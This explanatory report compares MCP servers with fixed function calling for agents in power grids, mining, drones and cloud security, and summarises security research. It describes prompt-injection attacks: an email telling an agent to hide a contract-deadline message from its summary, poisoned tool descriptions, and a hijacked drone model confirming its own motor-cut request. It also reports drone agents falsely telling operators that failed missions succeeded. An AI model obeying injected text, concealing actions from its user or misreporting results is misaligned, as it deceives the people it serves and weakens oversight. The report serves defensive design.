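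The two studies' results differ mostly because the attacker starts from a different place in each. Gasmi and colleagues let the attacker tamper with the messages that carry function definitions and arguments, while Maloyan and Namiot put the attacker inside an MCP server, which a fixed function interface doesn't have. A company can make both attacks much harder by protecting its connection to the model and writing its own servers. If it installs strangers' servers, its situation is closer to the one in the second study. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides, and 73% included instructions to run code straight from GitHub without checking its integrity.

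Maloyan and Namiot also tested restricting data flow between servers. Blocking it entirely reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 8.7%, but it also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. When the system instead asked the user before moving data between servers, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of tasks. These last two figures assume that users read each prompt carefully, which the tests of human approval give little reason to expect.

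### Indirect prompt injection through tool results

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. The attacker needs no access to the host, the tools or the conversation.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack through email. A user asks an agent to check for urgent messages, so the model calls a tool that reads the inbox, and the host adds the result to the model's input. The inbox includes a fake marketing email that contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The model calls a tool to mark the message as read, then gives the user a summary that looks normal.

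The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same input and cannot reliably tell them apart. A schema restricts what the model writes in a call, but it doesn't make the text the call returns trustworthy. A built-in function and an MCP tool that read the same inbox return the same email, so both designs have this weakness.

The agent's tools still limit what a hijacked model can do. If the agent in this example could only read email, the attacker could distort the summary but not mark anything as read.

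### Success rates on newer models

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers call these rates an upper bound because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates leave out harmful actions that the agent revealed. Including those, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. Revealed actions still matter when they are irreversible, such as cutting power to a hospital, because an honest report afterwards cannot undo them.

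Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents with ordinary tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a computer's screen and 2.51% on coding agents. These rates don't show that a coding agent's shell is safer than typed functions, because each setting had its own tasks and the coding scenarios may have been more like the models' safety training. The order also varied by model. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often when it operated a screen than when it used ordinary tools.

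Later models mostly resist attacks better, though the tests differ. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks in chat but 3.77% of indirect ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

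The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send many emails. VentureBeat reports results for the older Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1%. An operator therefore can't assume that a model's score in one setting applies in another.

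The measured success rate also depends on how researchers score the runs. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, the rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the runs and 15.4% when fixed checks were used. Models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs, so an operator who watches only for refusals would miss nearly all attacks.

All of these figures measure how often attacks succeed, not how much damage they do. An agent that wrongly issues a $20 refund in one of every 100 attacks may be a smaller risk than one that shuts down a substation in one of every 10,000.

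### Fewer tools

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested one model, Qwen3.8-27B, in three arrangements that varied the interface and the number of tools. The tests used a simulated company with 12 MCP servers and 42 tools. In plain MCP, Qwen saw every tool and made ordinary calls. In code mode, Qwen searched for tools and wrote a script to call them. In the third arrangement, a small router model first picked the tools for each task, about 2.4 on average, and Qwen then wrote a script using those.

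| Arrangement | Injection attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Plain MCP | 14.8% |
| Code mode | 9.3% |
| Router and code mode | 0% |

Each rate comes from 108 runs on six tasks, and only one style of attack worked. Attacks succeeded about 16 times against plain MCP and 10 times against code mode, a difference that could be chance. The zero rate occurred because the tools the attacker needed were usually not available. A fixed list of two or three functions would give the same protection.

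Using a router to choose the list of tools creates another weakness. Rai added one tool with a poisoned description to the catalogue. A router built on a general language model offered that tool to the agent in all 39 tasks when the description was worded as a demand, but in none when the wording was softer. A router trained to score tools offered it in 62% of tasks. Rai concludes that no system should use a router's output as an authorisation decision. The router can still shorten the list, as long as ordinary code then decides which calls to allow.

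Large catalogues also make it harder to keep the list short. With 2,000 tools, the search step that supplied the router's candidates found only 44% of the tools the tasks needed. When the router missed a needed tool, Rai's system let the agent search the full catalogue, which could also make the attacker's chosen tools available again.

In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, adding servers raised the attack success rate from 47.8% with one server to 78.3% with five, with one server compromised in each case. This test and Rai's pilot are each weak evidence on their own, but both suggest that giving an agent access to fewer tools leaves an attacker fewer opportunities.

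The evidence on code is less consistent. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) warns that scripts add attack routes that typed calls don't have, because a tool's output can flow straight into code that the system then runs. Rai's pilot found no increase in successful attacks, but in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of malicious servers, the framework that presented tools as code had the highest rate.

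### A scan of 90,200 public MCP tools

An attacker can sometimes exploit faults in a tool's own code instead of tricking the model. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, searched for such faults in 10,121 MCP servers, which together provided 90,200 tools. They collected the code from GitHub and four MCP directories between April and July 2025.

SCAN-MCP first finds the code behind each tool. A language model then looks for paths by which outside input could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file. It also looks for pairs of tools in which one could supply something the other uses. Ordinary code discards implausible chains, and the language model drafts a demonstration of each remaining fault, including its predicted effect.

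The scan produced 27,123 reports. About a third concerned access control, and nearly a third concerned injection, in which input ends up running as a command or query. In 8,422 reports (31%), the fault involved a chain of tools. One server, for example, had a tool that refused dangerous commands and another that wrote files. An attacker could write a forbidden command into a file and then run the file. A reviewer who checked each tool separately could easily miss this. A set of built-in functions can have the same problem.

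To find out how many of these reports were real faults, the researchers sampled 100 servers, on which SCAN-MCP had made 150 reports. Analysts set up the servers in isolated virtual machines, called the tools and checked whether the predicted effect occurred. It did in 124 cases (82.7%). Some of the other 26 may also be real, because analysts couldn't always obtain the accounts or services that a test needed. On the same servers, analysts confirmed only 27 of 141 reports from Semgrep, a scanner that uses fixed rules.

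Analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 chain reports. They then called only the last tool in each of those 19 chains, and the harmful effect never occurred, so the combination of tools was necessary under the conditions they tested.

Multiplying 27,123 by 82.7% would not reliably estimate the number of real faults, because servers with at least 50 tools produced 30.9% of all the chain reports but none of the reports in the sample, and several reports may describe the same fault. The scan also missed some real faults. With its filters off, SCAN-MCP found 44 more in the sample, along with hundreds of unconfirmed reports. The scan could not match about 11% of the tools to their code, and it did not look for chains across servers.

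A confirmed fault isn't always dangerous in use. Zha and colleagues assume that the attacker can call the server's tools, directly or through prompts, so a tool that runs any command counts as a fault even if its developer intended that. Such a tool may be acceptable on an engineer's isolated test machine, but on a server that strangers can reach, they could use it to run any command.

### Why public faults do not show that MCP code is worse

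Researchers can download thousands of MCP servers, but the functions inside a bank's or hospital's agent are usually private, so no comparable census of private function-calling code exists. The number of known faults in MCP servers, and Huang and colleagues' finding that 46.4% of servers had insecure authorisation, therefore partly reflect how easy the servers are to inspect.

The public collection includes anything that had a working link, a way to start and at least one tool, whether or not anyone used it for serious work, so it also isn't typical of what a careful company would install. Private functions may be better because a company reviews them before release, or worse because nobody outside the company checks them.

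Public code also lets outsiders help get faults fixed. Zha and colleagues reported that a widely used browser server could send a private file from the user's machine to an attacker's website. The maintainers at first considered the report out of scope, but fixed the problem about two weeks later. If the code had been a private function, the company's own reviewers would have had to find the fault.

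A fair comparison would run the same scanner on both kinds of code, written for similar jobs by similar teams, and confirm the reported faults in the same way. Companies could do this internally without publishing their code. Until some of them do this and share the totals, designers will learn more from testing the functions or servers they are considering than from general fault counts.

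## What designers of high-stakes systems have chosen

Designers of agents for power grids, a mine, drones and cloud security have described their tools in enough detail to compare them. Most chose MCP, including some who wanted tight control over the model. None of these agents was in routine operation when it was described, so the designs show what informed engineers consider sensible, but not how well their choices work over years of use.

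### Power-grid studies

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes pypowsybl-mcp, an open-source MCP server for a grid simulator. Both researchers work at RTE, which operates France's high-voltage grid and uses the simulator. The server has 34 tools in seven groups, such as inspecting the network, calculating power flows and drawing diagrams. Picault and Goubet built the tools around users' tasks instead of copying every function in the simulator. They argue that a model struggles to choose among many low-level functions, while very general ones are harder to control.

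The tools that modify power lines and other equipment change only a model of the network in the server's memory. But the server can also load networks from web addresses and export files, so its effects aren't limited to that model.

Picault and Goubet want each user's role to determine which tools the agent gets. Planning engineers could change the structure of the simulated network, for example, while staff who operate the grid could not. They have not built this yet. In early tests, including some on networks the size of RTE's own, the agent completed an N-1 analysis, which checks whether a grid would stay within its limits if any one component failed. They have not yet measured how often the agent succeeds.

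In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026) connected agents to PSS/E, Siemens's commercial grid simulator. The agent works through an MCP server that offers 21 approved functions, and doesn't operate PSS/E, the file system or the operating system directly. In one test, a user asked for a simulation of a short circuit in a Texas test network, lasting 0.3 seconds, with the results saved to a file. The agent carried out the whole study from that one request.

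Etingov and Biswas built two versions. One uses OpenAI's software and runs the model's own analysis code in an isolated environment, away from PSS/E. The other runs in Claude Code and includes a shell, which the list of 21 functions doesn't restrict. Both versions completed the sample studies on public data, but the researchers did not systematically repeat the runs.

*Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) describes a similar prototype built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US for local distribution networks. Its MCP server has 36 tools, nine of which manage voltage equipment in a simulated circuit. The paper calls the server a "capability firewall" because the model can reach the simulator only through these tools and can't run code of its own.

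Liu and colleagues also worried that a model might skip a step or call tools in the wrong order, so for three common jobs they wrote the sequence in ordinary code, and the model only picks the job. The same approach made the GitHub publishing workflow more predictable. Fixing the sequence doesn't guarantee identical answers, because one of the three jobs uses an optimisation method that normally involves random numbers.

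On a test network with 123 connection points, Grid-Orch found all 28 points where the voltage was too low. Its figures matched those from an engineer's script, as expected, because both used the same simulator. Individual jobs took 4 to 9 seconds with a cloud model and 8 to 16 seconds with a small local one.

One team building a grid agent chose MCP because earlier grid agents tied their functions to one program, and because one MCP server can work with cloud or local models. Local models matter to electricity companies whose control networks can't connect to the internet. However, much of this flexibility comes from four adapters the team wrote for different model systems, and those adapters could pass on built-in functions just as well.

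### A mine and a drone

The mining company Eramet is testing an agent system called EI2ROC at a working site. Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla (2026), in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity*, describe its tool interface as a native one that does the same job as MCP. If a dispatcher asks why performance fell last week, for example, a coordinating model passes the question to specialist models, which call functions such as `get_downtime_reasons()`.

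Software checks each call against the schema and the caller's permissions, limits the rate of calls and records them in a log that nobody can edit. The design also includes a check against health and safety rules, but this isn't active yet. For now, protection against dangerous actions depends on a setting that lets an agent only suggest actions, act after approval, or carry out certain reversible actions by itself. The functions that Guerin and colleagues name for the test only retrieve or compute information, so the trial provides little evidence of how well that setting would work.

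The test ran from April to June 2026 and covered several dozen questions. Four sample questions each took 70 to 130 seconds and cost 28 to 42 cents. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were correct.

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, an MCP server with 98 tools for flying small drones. It is the only system here whose tools moved real equipment. Ramos Silva and Burke treat the model as an untrusted commander, so ordinary code checks each command before it reaches the aircraft. It checks the caller's permissions, the aircraft's state, the requested height and speed, and whether the destination is inside a permitted zone. These checks add a median of 0.12 milliseconds.

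Of the 1,037 trials scored, 27 used real aircraft in netted cages, with a safety pilot holding a switch that could cut the motors. In 110 simulated trials, the user asked for a flight to a point 50 km away, outside the permitted zone. The model declined in 48 of these, and the server blocked the command in the other 62.

Another safeguard that failed was a confirmation step. When the model requests a dangerous action such as cutting the motors, the server returns a warning and a one-time code, which the model must send back to confirm. With a prompt injection in its input, Grok 4.20 with reasoning turned off sent back the code and cut the motors in all ten trials. The simulated aircraft was on the ground each time, but the confirmation step would have protected it no better in the air. A hijacked model can confirm its own request, so the confirmation has to come from a person through a separate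 channel.

Ramos Silva and Burke wrote both the server and the attack tests. They also repeated some failed flights after fixing faults, which raised the pass rates for ordinary missions.

### Designers who chose MCP for control

A cloud-security prototype goes further than the others in separating permissions. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, put a fake store of company files on Amazon's cloud and had an agent investigate anyone who opened it. The agent has four MCP tools, each running under its own identity:

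| Tool | What its identity may do |
|---|---|
| `cloudtrail_history` | Look up past events |
| `identity_context` | Read details of users, roles and the current caller |
| `s3_security_context` | Read a file store's security settings |
| `attack_graph` | Nothing outside the tool, which works on evidence already collected |

An attacker who tricks the agent into calling the wrong tool gets only that tool's permissions, and none of the four tools can change or delete anything. The agent fully reconstructed nine of ten staged intrusions.

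Manivannan and Alharthi give three reasons for choosing MCP over a model provider's own function calling. The first is that the tools work with models from different vendors, which is a real advantage, though they didn't test a second family of models. The second is that developers can add tools without retraining or reconfiguring the model. This barely distinguishes MCP from function calling, where a developer can add a function by including its definition in the next request. The third is that security research on MCP offers a clear vocabulary for discussing what an agent should be able to do, which could make a security review easier. The strongest protection in their design, the separate identities, comes from Amazon's permission system and would work equally well with the provider's function calling if the functions ran in separate processes.

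In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026) at the software company EPAM compared ways to build an assistant for programmers. They chose MCP for live company systems, such as issue trackers and code repositories, and rejected provider-native function calling because it puts tool definitions in one provider's format and ties the application to that provider. MCP also lets the team responsible for each system maintain its own tools, separately from the software that coordinates the agent.

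The designers rejected provider-specific definitions, although in most hosts models still request MCP tools through function calling. They kept the assistant's document search as a function inside the application because this was simple and added little overhead. They compared the options by reasoning about them and did not measure whether one interface made calls safer than another.

Grynets and colleagues rely on ordinary code, not MCP, for control. The model proposes a call, and the code checks it against a reviewed catalogue before anything runs. They tested these checks in a prototype that simulated actions instead of making real changes. They say a company must apply each user's permissions to live data before putting the assistant into service, but they haven't settled how to do this.

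### Fixed lists carried over MCP

| System | Stage | What the described tools can change | What the designers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| pypowsybl-mcp | Early version | A simulated network and exported files | One kind of study, without success rates |
| PSS/E agents | Proof of concept | Simulations and result files, and more through the shell in one version | Sample studies on public data |
| Grid-Orch | Prototype | A simulated circuit and its load data | Sample jobs on test networks |
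| EI2ROC | Trial at a working mine | Nothing | Cost and delay of four questions |
| DroneServer | Prototype | Simulated and real aircraft | 1,037 trials |
| Cloud-security agent | Prototype | Nothing | Ten staged intrusions |
| EPAM assistant | Prototype | Simulated records | Call checks, approvals and error handling |

Five of these systems use MCP to carry a fixed function interface. In pypowsybl-mcp, the PSS/E agents, Grid-Orch, DroneServer and the cloud-security agent, the designers wrote a closed set of functions for a known purpose and connected their own agent to it, without letting the agent look for other people's servers. EI2ROC has a similar design but doesn't adopt the full MCP standard, although its dispatcher turns each request into MCP's `tools/call` message.

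The tool list stays fixed in such a system because one team controls both the host and the server. If another department takes over the server, or the team connects a second, external server, the host needs an allowlist and pinned tool definitions to keep the list fixed.

Most of the grid work concerns studies. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) review research on language models in electricity networks. They describe a large group of agents that connect a model to simulators and other calculation tools. But another group covers planning and operations, including some systems that repeatedly adjust their decisions as conditions change. They recommend reporting a number only if a trusted tool calculated it and the result passed a separate check.

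Their own agent for fixing overloads and similar problems after equipment failures repaired 17 of 39 simulated cases. An engineer running a study can discard the 22 cases it failed to repair and still benefit from the rest, but that success rate would be unacceptable for an agent acting on a live grid.

This evidence comes from published prototypes. Companies that let agents operate live equipment may have good reasons to keep the details private, so the pattern may not hold for them.

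### The costs of upkeep and portability

DroneServer provides the best evidence that MCP makes it easier to change models. Twenty-two models from eleven families flew at least one scored trial with it, and switching providers meant changing only the code that translates tool definitions into the provider's format. On one of the two autopilot programs, pass rates on routine missions ranged from 60% to 100% across the main group of eleven models. A company that switches models can therefore keep its server, but it should repeat its tests.

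Long tool lists raise costs with either interface. DroneServer's tool definitions come to about 23,000 tokens, which the host sends with every request. EI2ROC's instructions and tool definitions take about 16,200 tokens at the start of each question, which costs roughly 5 cents. The researchers calculate that prompt caching, which stores this text for reuse, would reduce the cost to half a cent.

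MCP adds maintenance work. Grynets and colleagues list running the servers, managing authentication and handling day-to-day operation. They also had trouble with a ready-made adapter between MCP and LangChain, the library they used. Some versions lost structured data from tool results and others conflicted with the installed version of LangChain, so they wrote the connection with the official MCP library instead.

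Changes to the protocol can also mean more work. Pypowsybl-mcp uses a session number to track which network model a user is studying. MCP has since removed protocol sessions, so a server that relied on them would need an explicit identifier with each call.

Fixed functions avoid these compatibility problems, but developers must update the host when a connected system changes and adapt the functions for each additional application.

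Both designs need logs that show exactly what happened. Guerin and colleagues cite a study of deployed MCP systems in which ordinary logs often didn't show which tool an agent had called, on which server and with which arguments. Fixed functions aren't automatically better logged, since their developers also have to add logging, but an investigator usually has fewer programs to search.

### Dividing read tools from write tools

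A read tool only retrieves or computes information, while a write tool changes the system. In the EPAM design, the catalogue marks each tool as read-only or as having side effects. Once the software has checked a call, a read can run automatically, but a write must wait for a person to approve it. The approval applies only to that call, with those arguments, for the user who started it.

A tool's name may not show which group it belongs to. Grid-Orch can add a capacitor, but only in a simulation, even though this sounds like a write to the grid. The important distinction for a control room is whether a tool can change the live system. A simulated change can get the same light checks as a read, as long as the simulator has no connection to real equipment and works on its own copy of the data.

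Reading data still carries risks. In the cloud-security system, the agent reads Amazon logs that record file names, so an attacker could name a file with an instruction to the model. Manivannan and Alharthi identify this danger but haven't built the defence they recommend. Because all the agent's tools are read-only, a successful injection could make the report misleading or trigger unnecessary lookups, but it couldn't make the agent delete files.

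Some write actions should face fewer checks than others. DroneServer requires no confirmation code and sets no rate limit when the model commands the aircraft to land or return home. If the aircraft's position data is out of date, the server rejects commands that start movement but still allows those that bring the aircraft back safely. An electricity network has fewer actions that are always safe. Opening a breaker can protect a damaged line or cut off a hospital, so the company has to decide which checks to apply for each action and situation.

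The host also needs to check the system's state after each write. In 62 of the 124 failed trials in the drone study, the model told the operator that the mission had succeeded. In 23 of those 62, the server had sent a true message that was easy to misread, usually "success" when it had accepted a movement command but the aircraft hadn't yet moved. A tool that has only accepted a command should therefore return something like "request accepted", and the host should report success only after a separate measurement confirms the result.

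Timing should stay in ordinary code too. Models asked to hover for about ten seconds came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials, because a model has no clock and must make another call to let time pass. If an engineer wants a temporary voltage change, one function should therefore apply it and reverse it at a set time, so that the company doesn't rely on the model to make a second call to end it.

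### Official guidance

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as those in power networks and water treatment. The main guidance on using AI in it is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

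The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because the models may be unreliable or invent information. They don't prohibit all AI control, but they advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop and to make sure that any AI-enabled process can fall back to conventional automation or manual operation.

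The guidance also supports separating reads from writes at the network level. It encourages operators to push data from the control network to the AI system, so that the system doesn't need a permanent connection into that network. An agent can then study recent readings without a route for sending commands back. The agencies expect language models to run mainly on business networks, possibly working with exported data, and more specialised predictive models to run closer to the equipment.

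Another joint guide, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, followed in spring 2026. In its announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called rigorous monitoring and human oversight essential.

In May, the NSA published guidance on the protocol itself, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). The agency calls MCP promising but warns that its security depends heavily on how carefully people implement it. It advises caution with automatic tool discovery unless the organisation can verify where tools come from or check authorisation. It also warns that a server can change its behaviour after approval without users noticing, and that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers.

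The NSA recommends running servers locally for private data, isolating each tool, and giving it only the access it needs. Hosts should check arguments against expected ranges as well as schemas. Logs should record the exact arguments and the identities involved in every call.

The agency based this advice on the November 2025 version of MCP, so some of its comments about sessions are out of date, but its central criticism still applies. Neither the December principles nor the MCP guidance includes a test comparing fixed functions with MCP, but they give good reasons for a company to write or review its own closed list of tools and to keep that list away from live controls where possible.

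### Six tools in a control room

Suppose an electricity company wants an agent to help its control-room staff. The host runs on the business network, and the control network sends copies of its readings out to it. The agent has no shell. The company considers six tools:

| Tool | Model's access | Upkeep | Portability | Delay | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | MCP, read-only | One server and a data copy | Works with several hosts | Readings lag slightly | Log the query and the age of the data |
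| Document search | MCP, read-only | Keep the index current | Works with several hosts | Short search time | Record the document and edition |
| Simulation | MCP, fixed list | Update it with the simulator | Works with several hosts | Seconds or longer | Save the inputs and results |
| Draft schedule | Fixed function | Host release for each change | Needs adapting for another host | Staff review before use | Keep every version and its author |
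| Set-point change | Fixed function with approval | Host release and new safety tests | Needs adapting for another host | Waits for an operator | Log the request, approver and measured result |
| Breaker operation | None | None for the agent | None | Operator acts manually | Use the existing control-room log |

Several applications could use live telemetry, such as voltages and line loads, so one shared MCP server saves work. The server reads only the copy of the data held outside the control network and has no credential for the original system. Each reading needs a time stamp, because an operator could make a bad decision from a voltage that was correct ten minutes ago but may have changed since. Readings may also be sensitive, so the agent shouldn't have a tool that can send them to outside addresses.

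Staff in planning, maintenance and the control room all need to search manuals and procedures. The team that manages these documents can run the search server and update it for everyone. The host should treat the text as untrusted, because a document from a supplier could contain a prompt injection. Search results should also show each document's edition, so that staff don't follow a procedure the company has replaced.

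For simulation, the company can follow the RTE and Grid-Orch designs and offer a closed list of study functions over MCP. Engineers can then use the same simulator with a new model or another host. The server should accept network files only from an approved folder and run where it cannot reach live equipment. If a model chooses the wrong study, it wastes time and could mislead an engineer who doesn't check the inputs, but it doesn't change the power supply.

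The draft-schedule tool can write, but it saves only a proposal for which generators or lines will be in service. A fixed function suits this tool because only this host needs it, and the function can take the author's identity directly from the login. The agent's credential must not permit publication. An operator publishes the schedule in the existing scheduling system, which runs its normal checks again.

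To change a set-point, the agent calls a narrow, fixed function that sends a request for a new target voltage to a queue at the edge of the control network. An operator approves the request in the control system's own interface, and the device's controller enforces the limits on each change and on the hourly total. The automatic voltage control keeps working if the agent fails.

An MCP server with the same frozen function could be just as safe, but for one host it would add a server to maintain and definitions to pin, with little benefit. If five applications needed to request set-point changes, one well-protected MCP server would be easier to inspect than five copies of the function. The server's added delay matters little to the choice, because the model and the operator take far longer to respond.

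**Breaker operation.** The agent can use the simulation to explain the likely effect of opening a breaker, but it has no tool, credential or network route to open one. In a sudden fault, automatic protection equipment has to react in a fraction of a second. A model is too slow for that, since a typical response took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds in the drone study and response time has no upper limit. Planned switching leaves more time, but an operator has to check the line and any repair crew anyway, so letting the agent send the final command would save very little work.

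The company could instead let the agent request breaker operations, with two people approving each one. That would be reasonable if staff had to enter long sequences by hand and often made mistakes. Before allowing it, the company should test in a simulator whether the agent reduces those mistakes, including when records are wrong or an attacker has planted instructions.
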